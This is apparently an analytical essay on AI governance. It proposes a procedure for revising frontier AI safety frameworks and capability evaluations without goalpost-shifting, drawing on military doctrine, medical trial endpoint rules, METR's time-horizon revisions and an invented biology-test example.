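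The high-reliability findings may not carry over well to AI either. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, doubt that the findings are much use for complex, high-risk systems. A carrier crew can practise the same landings thousands of times with much the same aircraft, whereas an AI developer may have a new model before it understands the last one. A forum post, *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies*, adds that a leading book on the subject recommends changes to an organisation's culture without reporting that anyone had tried them and found they worked.

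### How AI development differs from war

Armies get feedback on a failed doctrine because it leads them to lose battles and lives. A frontier safety framework is meant to prevent a catastrophe, so if none occurs, the framework may have worked or the danger may never have been there.

A clean record is also weaker evidence than it looks. Before *Challenger* exploded, the shuttle had completed 24 missions without losing a crew. If every flight had carried a 12% chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights would still have been 0.88²⁴, or about 5%, so the record could not confidently rule out a risk that high. An AI developer's record of safe releases is even weaker evidence, because its next model will be more capable than the ones that did no harm.

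Without clear feedback, it is hard to prove that a rule has failed, and nobody faces obvious consequences for loosening one. Changing a law takes effort, so without such proof, outdated laws tend to stay in place. A company can change its own policy much more easily, so the lack of feedback gives it more room to loosen standards it would otherwise fail to meet.

Ludendorff could impose a new defensive doctrine on the whole German army, but no one has that power over AI developers. A company that keeps a strict rule may fall behind competitors that don't, which pushes each company towards goalpost-shifting. Competition can also stop companies from strengthening a weak standard they share. Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed having the option to slow or pause development, but the Future of Life Institute found that such calls depend on companies in several countries stopping together, and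 that no company had committed to stopping first.

A developer that weakens its safeguards may get ahead of its rivals, whereas an army that adopts a worse doctrine to keep up with its enemy is more likely to lose.

Barkett and colleagues suggest a way to detect this pressure. Revisions should follow new information about safety if companies are learning, and competitive events if they are drifting. The record so far is mixed. Anthropic's stricter safeguards in May 2025 followed an inconclusive test, OpenAI's permission to relax its safeguards explicitly depends on what competitors do, and Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite cited both inconclusive tests and competition. Timing alone won't distinguish learning from drift, because rivals release models so often that almost any revision will come soon after a competitive event.

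**Speed.** The Mark 14 stayed in service long enough for the navy to find its faults and fix them. AI developers replace their models within months, so a careful study may describe a model that hardly anyone still uses, as the biology trial did. This makes goalpost-shifting by companies more likely, because they have good reasons to change their tests often and can easily slip an unjustified change in among the justified ones. Laws are more likely to change too slowly, because the basis for a legal threshold can disappear before legislators agree to amend it.

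American submariners wanted to know whether their torpedoes worked because their lives depended on it. A developer earns revenue soon after a test clears its model, while much of the harm from a mistaken clearance would fall on other people, perhaps years later. This difference creates the clearest incentive to shift the goalposts. Lawsuits, lost customers and delays can make a mistaken clearance expensive for the developer too, but only if people notice the harm and trace it to the model.

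## What revision procedure would avoid both rigidity and constant change?

Nobody has adopted all of the procedure proposed below, but AI developers, evaluators and medical researchers have tried most of its parts separately. It is meant to let a developer replace a broken test within months, while making it slow and conspicuous to weaken a threshold or a promise.

| Part | Purpose | Who has tried something similar |
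|---|---|---|
| Conditions for invalidity | Settle in advance when a test stops counting | METR, for its time horizons |
| Default | Decide how to treat models until a replacement exists | Anthropic and OpenAI, in 2025 |
| Separate approvals | Make tests easier to change than promises | Anthropic, in part |
| Overlap | Show which results change only because the test did | METR, in January 2026 |
| Scheduled reviews, with limits between them | Stop a company from loosening a rule to fit a result | Medical researchers; no known case at an AI developer |
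| Outside assessors | Check the fault and the replacement | METR, at several developers |
| Public log | Let outsiders follow and challenge changes | Anthropic, in part |

### When a test stops counting

Before it tests a model, a developer should write down what would make it stop relying on the test. Four conditions cover most of the failures that evaluators have met so far:

- The test has saturated.
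- Another team raises the score substantially just by giving the model better tools or instructions.
- Reasonable ways of analysing the same results put the model on different sides of the threshold.
- The results conflict with what people manage to do with the model in practice.

The condition about analysis matters more as a test saturates. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of 12 hours on all tasks, but only about seven if METR excludes the public ones. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, so either figure is defensible, and a threshold of ten hours would fall between them. METR also calculated that if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, which it did not, its estimated horizon would drop to nine hours because the fitted curve would become steeper. A test should not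 decide a close case if better performance can lower the score.

Developers should also record whether a fault pushes the result up or down. In February 2026 METR said that its own trial of how much AI speeds up programmers was unreliable. Some programmers had refused to take part, or had held back work that they expected AI to speed up, so the true effect was probably larger than the data suggested. The trial's estimate could still serve as a rough lower bound. Similarly, a fault that makes a test understate danger casts doubt on results that clear a model, while a fault that makes it overstate danger mainly casts doubt on results that flag one.

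To check these conditions, a company needs staff who keep trying to break its own tests. The list will also miss some problems, since few people would have predicted that programmers would hold back work. The proposal therefore lets the head of testing or an outside assessor withdraw a test for an unlisted reason, if they put that reason in writing. A company might be able to abuse this power to get rid of an unwelcome alarm, depending on what happens after a test is withdrawn.

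### What applies until a replacement exists

When a test fails, the developer has to decide how to treat every model that relied on it, including those already released.

A company could treat a model as over the threshold when its evaluation proves invalid. Anthropic's policy required this from October 2024 until February 2026 whenever the company could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold. The main advantage is that a company gains nothing by throwing out a test that flags its new model, because the model still counts as over the threshold.

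The drawback is that doubt about a test is not evidence of danger. In the earlier worked example, a model that passed a sound test had a 1.2% chance of being dangerous, and one that passed a test with poor elicitation had an 8% chance. Safeguards are worth applying if the harm they would prevent, multiplied by the chance that the model is dangerous, exceeds their cost. The harm must therefore be more than about 82 times the cost at 1.2%, and more than about 13 times at 8%. A filter that helps prevent an epidemic easily meets either condition. The case for halting development is less clear, because a halt costs far more and may prevent little harm if a competitor releases a similar model.

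This default also gives employees a reason to keep quiet about faults, because reporting one sets off expensive measures. Karnofsky described similar pressure at Anthropic over the old thresholds.

**Keeping the existing safeguards** takes little effort and stops a company from using a failed test as an excuse to remove protections. But it does nothing about a new, stronger model, and it gives the company no reason to replace the test quickly. It also assumes the safeguards are running, and The Next Web reported that for eleven months they were not running on Anthropic's contractor platforms.

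Deciding case by case lets a developer consider everything it knows about the model. But the people deciding also know which answer would allow a release, and they can choose among plausible arguments much as they could choose among five tests.

The proposal combines these options according to what the threshold requires:

- A failed test is never a reason to remove existing safeguards.
- If the developer has the required safeguards, or can build them quickly, it treats the model as over the threshold.
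- If the threshold calls for a halt in development, or for safeguards that nobody can yet build, the developer suspends wider release and larger training runs for 30 days. Its board then decides what to do and publishes its reasons, along with an outside assessor's advice. A decision to carry on expires after 90 days unless the board renews it.

The rule for halts is the weakest part of this procedure, because the board could keep renewing its decision and the 30- and 90-day periods are guesses. An automatic halt would be stricter in theory, but Anthropic withdrew a promise of that kind before it applied.

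### Who approves each change

| Change | Who approves it | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing a test | Head of testing or an outside assessor, either alone | Immediately |
| Replacing a test | Head of testing and an outside assessor together | After an overlap with the old test |
| Loosening a threshold | Board, after an outside assessor publishes an opinion | At a scheduled review |
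| Loosening a commitment | Board and a body independent of management | At a scheduled review, after 60 days' public notice |

This lets testers experiment freely while the company keeps central control of its standards. Hunzeker recommends a loosely similar mix for armies.

Anthropic has some of this structure. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes to it, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. A small clarification therefore goes through the same process as a change that weakens a promise, while a new test needs no board approval.

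If technical repairs and threshold changes have separate approvals, a developer can disguise one as the other. Raising the test score that triggers an alarm looks like a technical repair but can have the same effect as raising the threshold, as the dispute over Europe's car-emissions factor showed. The proposal therefore classifies a change by its effect. The developer applies the old and new versions to models it has already assessed. If any model moves from above the line to below it, the board must approve the change, whatever the developer calls it.

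Board review will delay some legitimate fixes. When a developer corrects a test that really was too sensitive, some models should fall below the threshold, and the board will have to spend time on a change that the testers already know is right.

### Should loosening need more proof than tightening?

There are good reasons to require more proof for loosening a rule than for tightening one. Wrongly clearing a model can do far more harm than a false alarm, and the company usually profits from looser rules, so its judgement is less reliable when it decides to loosen them.

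The reply is that this makes overcautious mistakes permanent. Suppose a new framework contains ten mistaken rules, five too strict and five too lax. If the developer corrects all the lax ones but can prove its case against only two of the strict ones, three needlessly strict rules remain, and later revisions will add more. Such rules can distort safety work, as Karnofsky argued about Anthropic's old policy in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. A developer that can't remove such rules one at a time is also more likely to rewrite everything at once and drop good rules along with the bad.

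The best procedure treats precautions differently from rules that rest on evidence. When a developer applies safeguards only because a test has proved invalid, it should label them as precautions. If a valid replacement test then shows that the model is below the threshold, the precautions end without further proof. If the developer tightens other rules in a hurry, the board must justify them at the next scheduled review or let them lapse.

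Before a developer loosens an established rule, the proposal also requires someone outside the company to confirm the fault, and the company to say what later finding would show that the change was wrong. Anthropic's safety roadmap has a narrower version of this idea. The company says it will try not to make its goals less ambitious simply because it can't achieve them, but it could still loosen them for better reasons.

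Some rules will still stay too strict for too long. That is acceptable for thresholds that concern mass deaths, but a framework that applied the same standard to minor reporting duties would soon become unworkable.

### Running the old and new tests together

METR's change from Time Horizon 1.0 to 1.1 in January 2026 shows how an evaluator can replace a test and still compare new results with old ones. METR removed 15 of its original 170 tasks and revised 53, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or models could easily cheat. It also added 73 tasks, and the number that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. It replaced its own testing software with Inspect, a program from the UK's AI Security Institute.

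METR then ran 14 earlier models on the new version, and some got very different results. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214 and Claude Opus 4.5's from 289 to 320, while one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Without this rescoring, someone comparing GPT-5's old figure with Opus 4.5's new one might have concluded that horizons had grown 2.3-fold between the two models. The growth was 1.5-fold on the new version and 2.1-fold on the old one.

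METR had changed the tasks and the software at the same time, so it ran three models on all four combinations of old and new tasks and software to work out which change had affected the results.

| Horizon in minutes | Old tasks, old software | Old tasks, new software | New tasks, old software | New tasks, new software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
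| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

The new tasks raised o3's horizon with both the old and the new software. The new software lowered it on the old tasks but made almost no difference on the new ones. METR concluded that most of the changes came from the new tasks and random variation between runs, and a relatively small share from the software.

Rescoring did not make the two versions fully comparable. METR did not rescore all 33 models it had scored on the old version, because some were no longer available and others would have needed major software changes. When it kept the old figures for the three earliest models, the long-run doubling time stayed at about 196 days. Among models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty, because it had no rigid criteria for choosing them.

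A developer with a threshold of three hours would have faced a harder question, because GPT-5 was below that level on the old version and above it on the new one. The developer could convert the threshold to an equivalent level on the new version, which would keep GPT-5 below it. On a logarithmic scale, three hours lies about 36% of the way from GPT-5's old figure to Opus 4.5's. The same point between their new figures is about 247 minutes, so the new threshold would be roughly four hours.

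Moving the threshold makes sense if the developer originally set it by comparison with known models. If the developer chose three hours because the ability to complete tasks of that length is dangerous in itself, the threshold should stay where it is and the developer should accept that it had underestimated GPT-5. The developer should say in advance which kind of threshold it has, because otherwise it can choose whether to move the threshold based on which result it prefers when the evaluation changes.

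Running the old and new tests side by side takes time, and the developer has to keep some old models available for it. Although the old test is known to be faulty, running it during this overlap shows which results have changed because of the new test. The developer uses it only for this comparison and no longer bases any decisions on it.

A more serious problem is that a new test could become saturated before an overlap of several months ends. METR's progress report for December to February already described the new tasks as nearly saturated. The proposal therefore sets a minimum number of models for the overlap instead of a minimum time. The developer should rescore at least four models, including some on each side of the threshold if possible.

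### When medical researchers may change a trial

Medical researchers have long debated when they may change a study that is already running. They usually choose the main outcome, called the primary endpoint, before the study begins. Evans (2007), in *When and How Can Endpoints Be Changed*, explains that failing to do this can introduce bias and allow manipulation. New information, such as results from another trial or the discovery of a better measure, can still justify changing the endpoint.

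The people running a blinded trial do not know which patients received the treatment until the end. A change they make before unblinding is less likely to favour the treatment, because they cannot see how well it is working. ICH's *Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (1998), international guidance for drug trials, states that redefining the main outcome after unblinding is almost always unacceptable.

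*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting trials, gives two examples of how researchers explained changes to a trial. In one, a safety board looked at masked data and found fewer deaths than expected, too few for the trial to reach its planned size and precision. The organisers added a second main outcome, which counted hospital admissions for heart disease as well as deaths. In the other, researchers studying eczema learned from new evidence that a smaller improvement than they had assumed was probably more than measurement error. They raised their recruitment target from 200 people to 303 to detect it.

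A well-timed revision can still arouse suspicion. The ISCHEMIA trial compared early heart procedures with drug treatment alone. In January 2018, 11 months before the seven-year trial was due to finish, its public record showed a wider primary endpoint, with five kinds of event instead of two. The 2012 protocol had allowed an independent panel to extend the trial or change the endpoint if there were fewer events than expected across both groups combined. But *Downstream Change of the Primary Endpoint in the ISCHEMIA Trial* points out that the full protocol appeared on the public register only in February 2018, after the change. It also argues that a longer trial would have preserved the original question. The researchers published results for both endpoints, and neither showed a significant difference, so readers could see that the change had not altered the main conclusion.

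Knowing the next model's score could bias how an AI developer revises a test. The closest equivalent to revising a medical trial before unblinding is to choose the new test, and the score that will count as an alarm, before anyone runs the next model on it. This would hide less than blinding does in medicine, because employees who use the model every day can guess roughly how it will do. An outside assessor could help by keeping some of the questions secret until the developer has committed to the test and the alarm score.

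### Fixed dates for loosening

The proposal calls for two reviews a year. The developer may withdraw or replace tests and tighten any rule between reviews, but it may loosen a threshold or commitment only at a review. A looser rule applies only to models that the developer starts testing after that review.

Anthropic's regular risk reports would give it natural dates for such reviews, but it can change its policy at any time. It issued four new versions between 2 April and 8 July 2026, and three of them reworded a threshold. With a twice-yearly limit, Anthropic would have had to consider these changes together, and readers could more easily have seen their combined effect.

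The drawback is that a badly worded threshold might stay in force for six months, during which a developer could release several models. The proposal makes an exception for clarifications that would not change the result for any model already assessed. A company that discovers a serious mistake just after a review will still have to wait to correct it if the mistake makes the framework too strict.

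### Outside assessors with access to the evidence

Most of these rules depend on an outside reviewer who can check the company's claims. Anthropic's terms for reviewers of its risk reports are a good start. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company and no close personal ties to its staff. They receive a nearly complete version of the report and can publish their criticism, apart from confidential details. The Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the company's choice of reviewer.

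But under the terms, reviewers receive a report, which may not be enough to identify a badly run test. To do that, an assessor needs the questions, the software, the records of individual attempts and permission to rerun the test. Anthropic also commissions a roughly annual check of whether it followed its own procedures, but the check doesn't cover the substance of its decisions.

Assessors should judge the test and the model separately. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, though METR agreed that the risk was very low. A single verdict of "low risk" would have led readers to think the company's evidence was sound.

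Capacity is the main obstacle. METR warns that it cannot promise to measure every notable model, and few other organisations can do this work. Sharing biology tests with more people also makes leaks more likely. If most developers used the same assessor, its blind spots would affect all of them.

### A public log with reasons

Each entry in the log should give the date, the old and new wording, the reason for the change, who approved it and any model whose result it alters. Anthropic already publishes some of this. Its archive of former safety goals keeps each goal's original wording, target date and outcome. In May 2026 Anthropic's policy page linked to marked-up comparisons for several recent versions, but not for version 3.0, the most extensive rewrite.

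The log should cover even changes that seem harmless. *COMPare* examined how researchers responded to criticism of 58 misreported medical trials. Some replied that they had settled their outcomes before unblinding, but the reporting rules required them to declare and explain any change made after the trial began.

A developer may have to withhold the details of a biology test because describing its fault could help someone build a weapon. It can still log that the fault existed and which models it affected. The log depends on the company's honesty, a weakness Williams and Freund also see in Anthropic's risk reports, so assessors should be able to add their own entries.

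### An invented biology test, from fault to replacement

Suppose a developer tests whether a model can identify what went wrong in 200 photographs of failed laboratory experiments. A score below 60% supports a rule-out argument that the model can't give a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon. Under the developer's framework, the test no longer supports that argument if another team raises a model's score by ten points or more without retraining it. Model A, already public, scored 44%, and Model B, due out on 1 March 2027, scored 52%. The developer has built the filters required above the threshold but doesn't use them on either model.

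| Date in 2027 | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January | A rerun gives Model B 71%, because the developer's software had been shrinking the photographs | Outside assessor |
| 13 January | The developer withdraws the test and records this in the log | Head of testing |
| 13 January | Models A and B count as over the threshold | Nobody; the default applies |
| 29 January | The filters start running on Model A, and the assessor confirms that they work | Head of safeguards |
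| 1 February | A request to raise the cut-off to 75% has to wait for the July review | Nobody; the limit on loosening applies |
| 1 March | Model B comes out on time, with filters | Chief executive |
| 12 April | The developer fixes the new test's cut-off, before anyone runs Model C on it | Board, with the assessor's agreement |
| 7 June | The new test replaces the old one after an overlap | Head of testing and assessor |
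| 5 July | Verified laboratories get access with fewer filters, after public notice in May | Board and independent trustees |

The sales team makes the February request, pointing out that human experts score 74% on the old test. The team may be right that the 60% cut-off was too strict. But raising it to 75% would put both models below it, so the head of testing can't approve the change as a repair.

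The new test has 300 fresh questions with full-size photographs. To choose a cut-off, the developer runs a small study in which novices troubleshoot a harmless experiment with models of different strengths. Models that score below 60% on the new test give the novices no noticeable advantage over the internet alone. The board sets the cut-off lower, at 50%, because a study that small could have missed a real effect. The developer and the assessor then score four models on both tests.

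| | Old test, shrunken photographs | Old test, full-size photographs | New test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| Older model | 31% | 38% | 33% |
| Model A | 44% | 63% | 64% |
| Model B | 52% | 71% | 72% |
| Model C, a small new model | 36% | 47% | 41% |

The repaired test and the new one give the same result for all four models, which is some reassurance that the new cut-off has not changed the standard. Models A and B keep their filters, now because a working test puts them over the threshold. Model C can be released without filters. If the two tests had given different results for a model, the stricter result would have applied until the assessor found out why.

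The process takes just under five months and does not delay Model B. This is partly luck, because the assessor had the test software and so could find the fault, and the developer had already built its filters.

The same fault would be much harder to deal with if the threshold required a halt in development. The company would suspend larger training runs for 30 days because its software mishandled photographs, and the board would then have to decide, without a working test, whether to resume.
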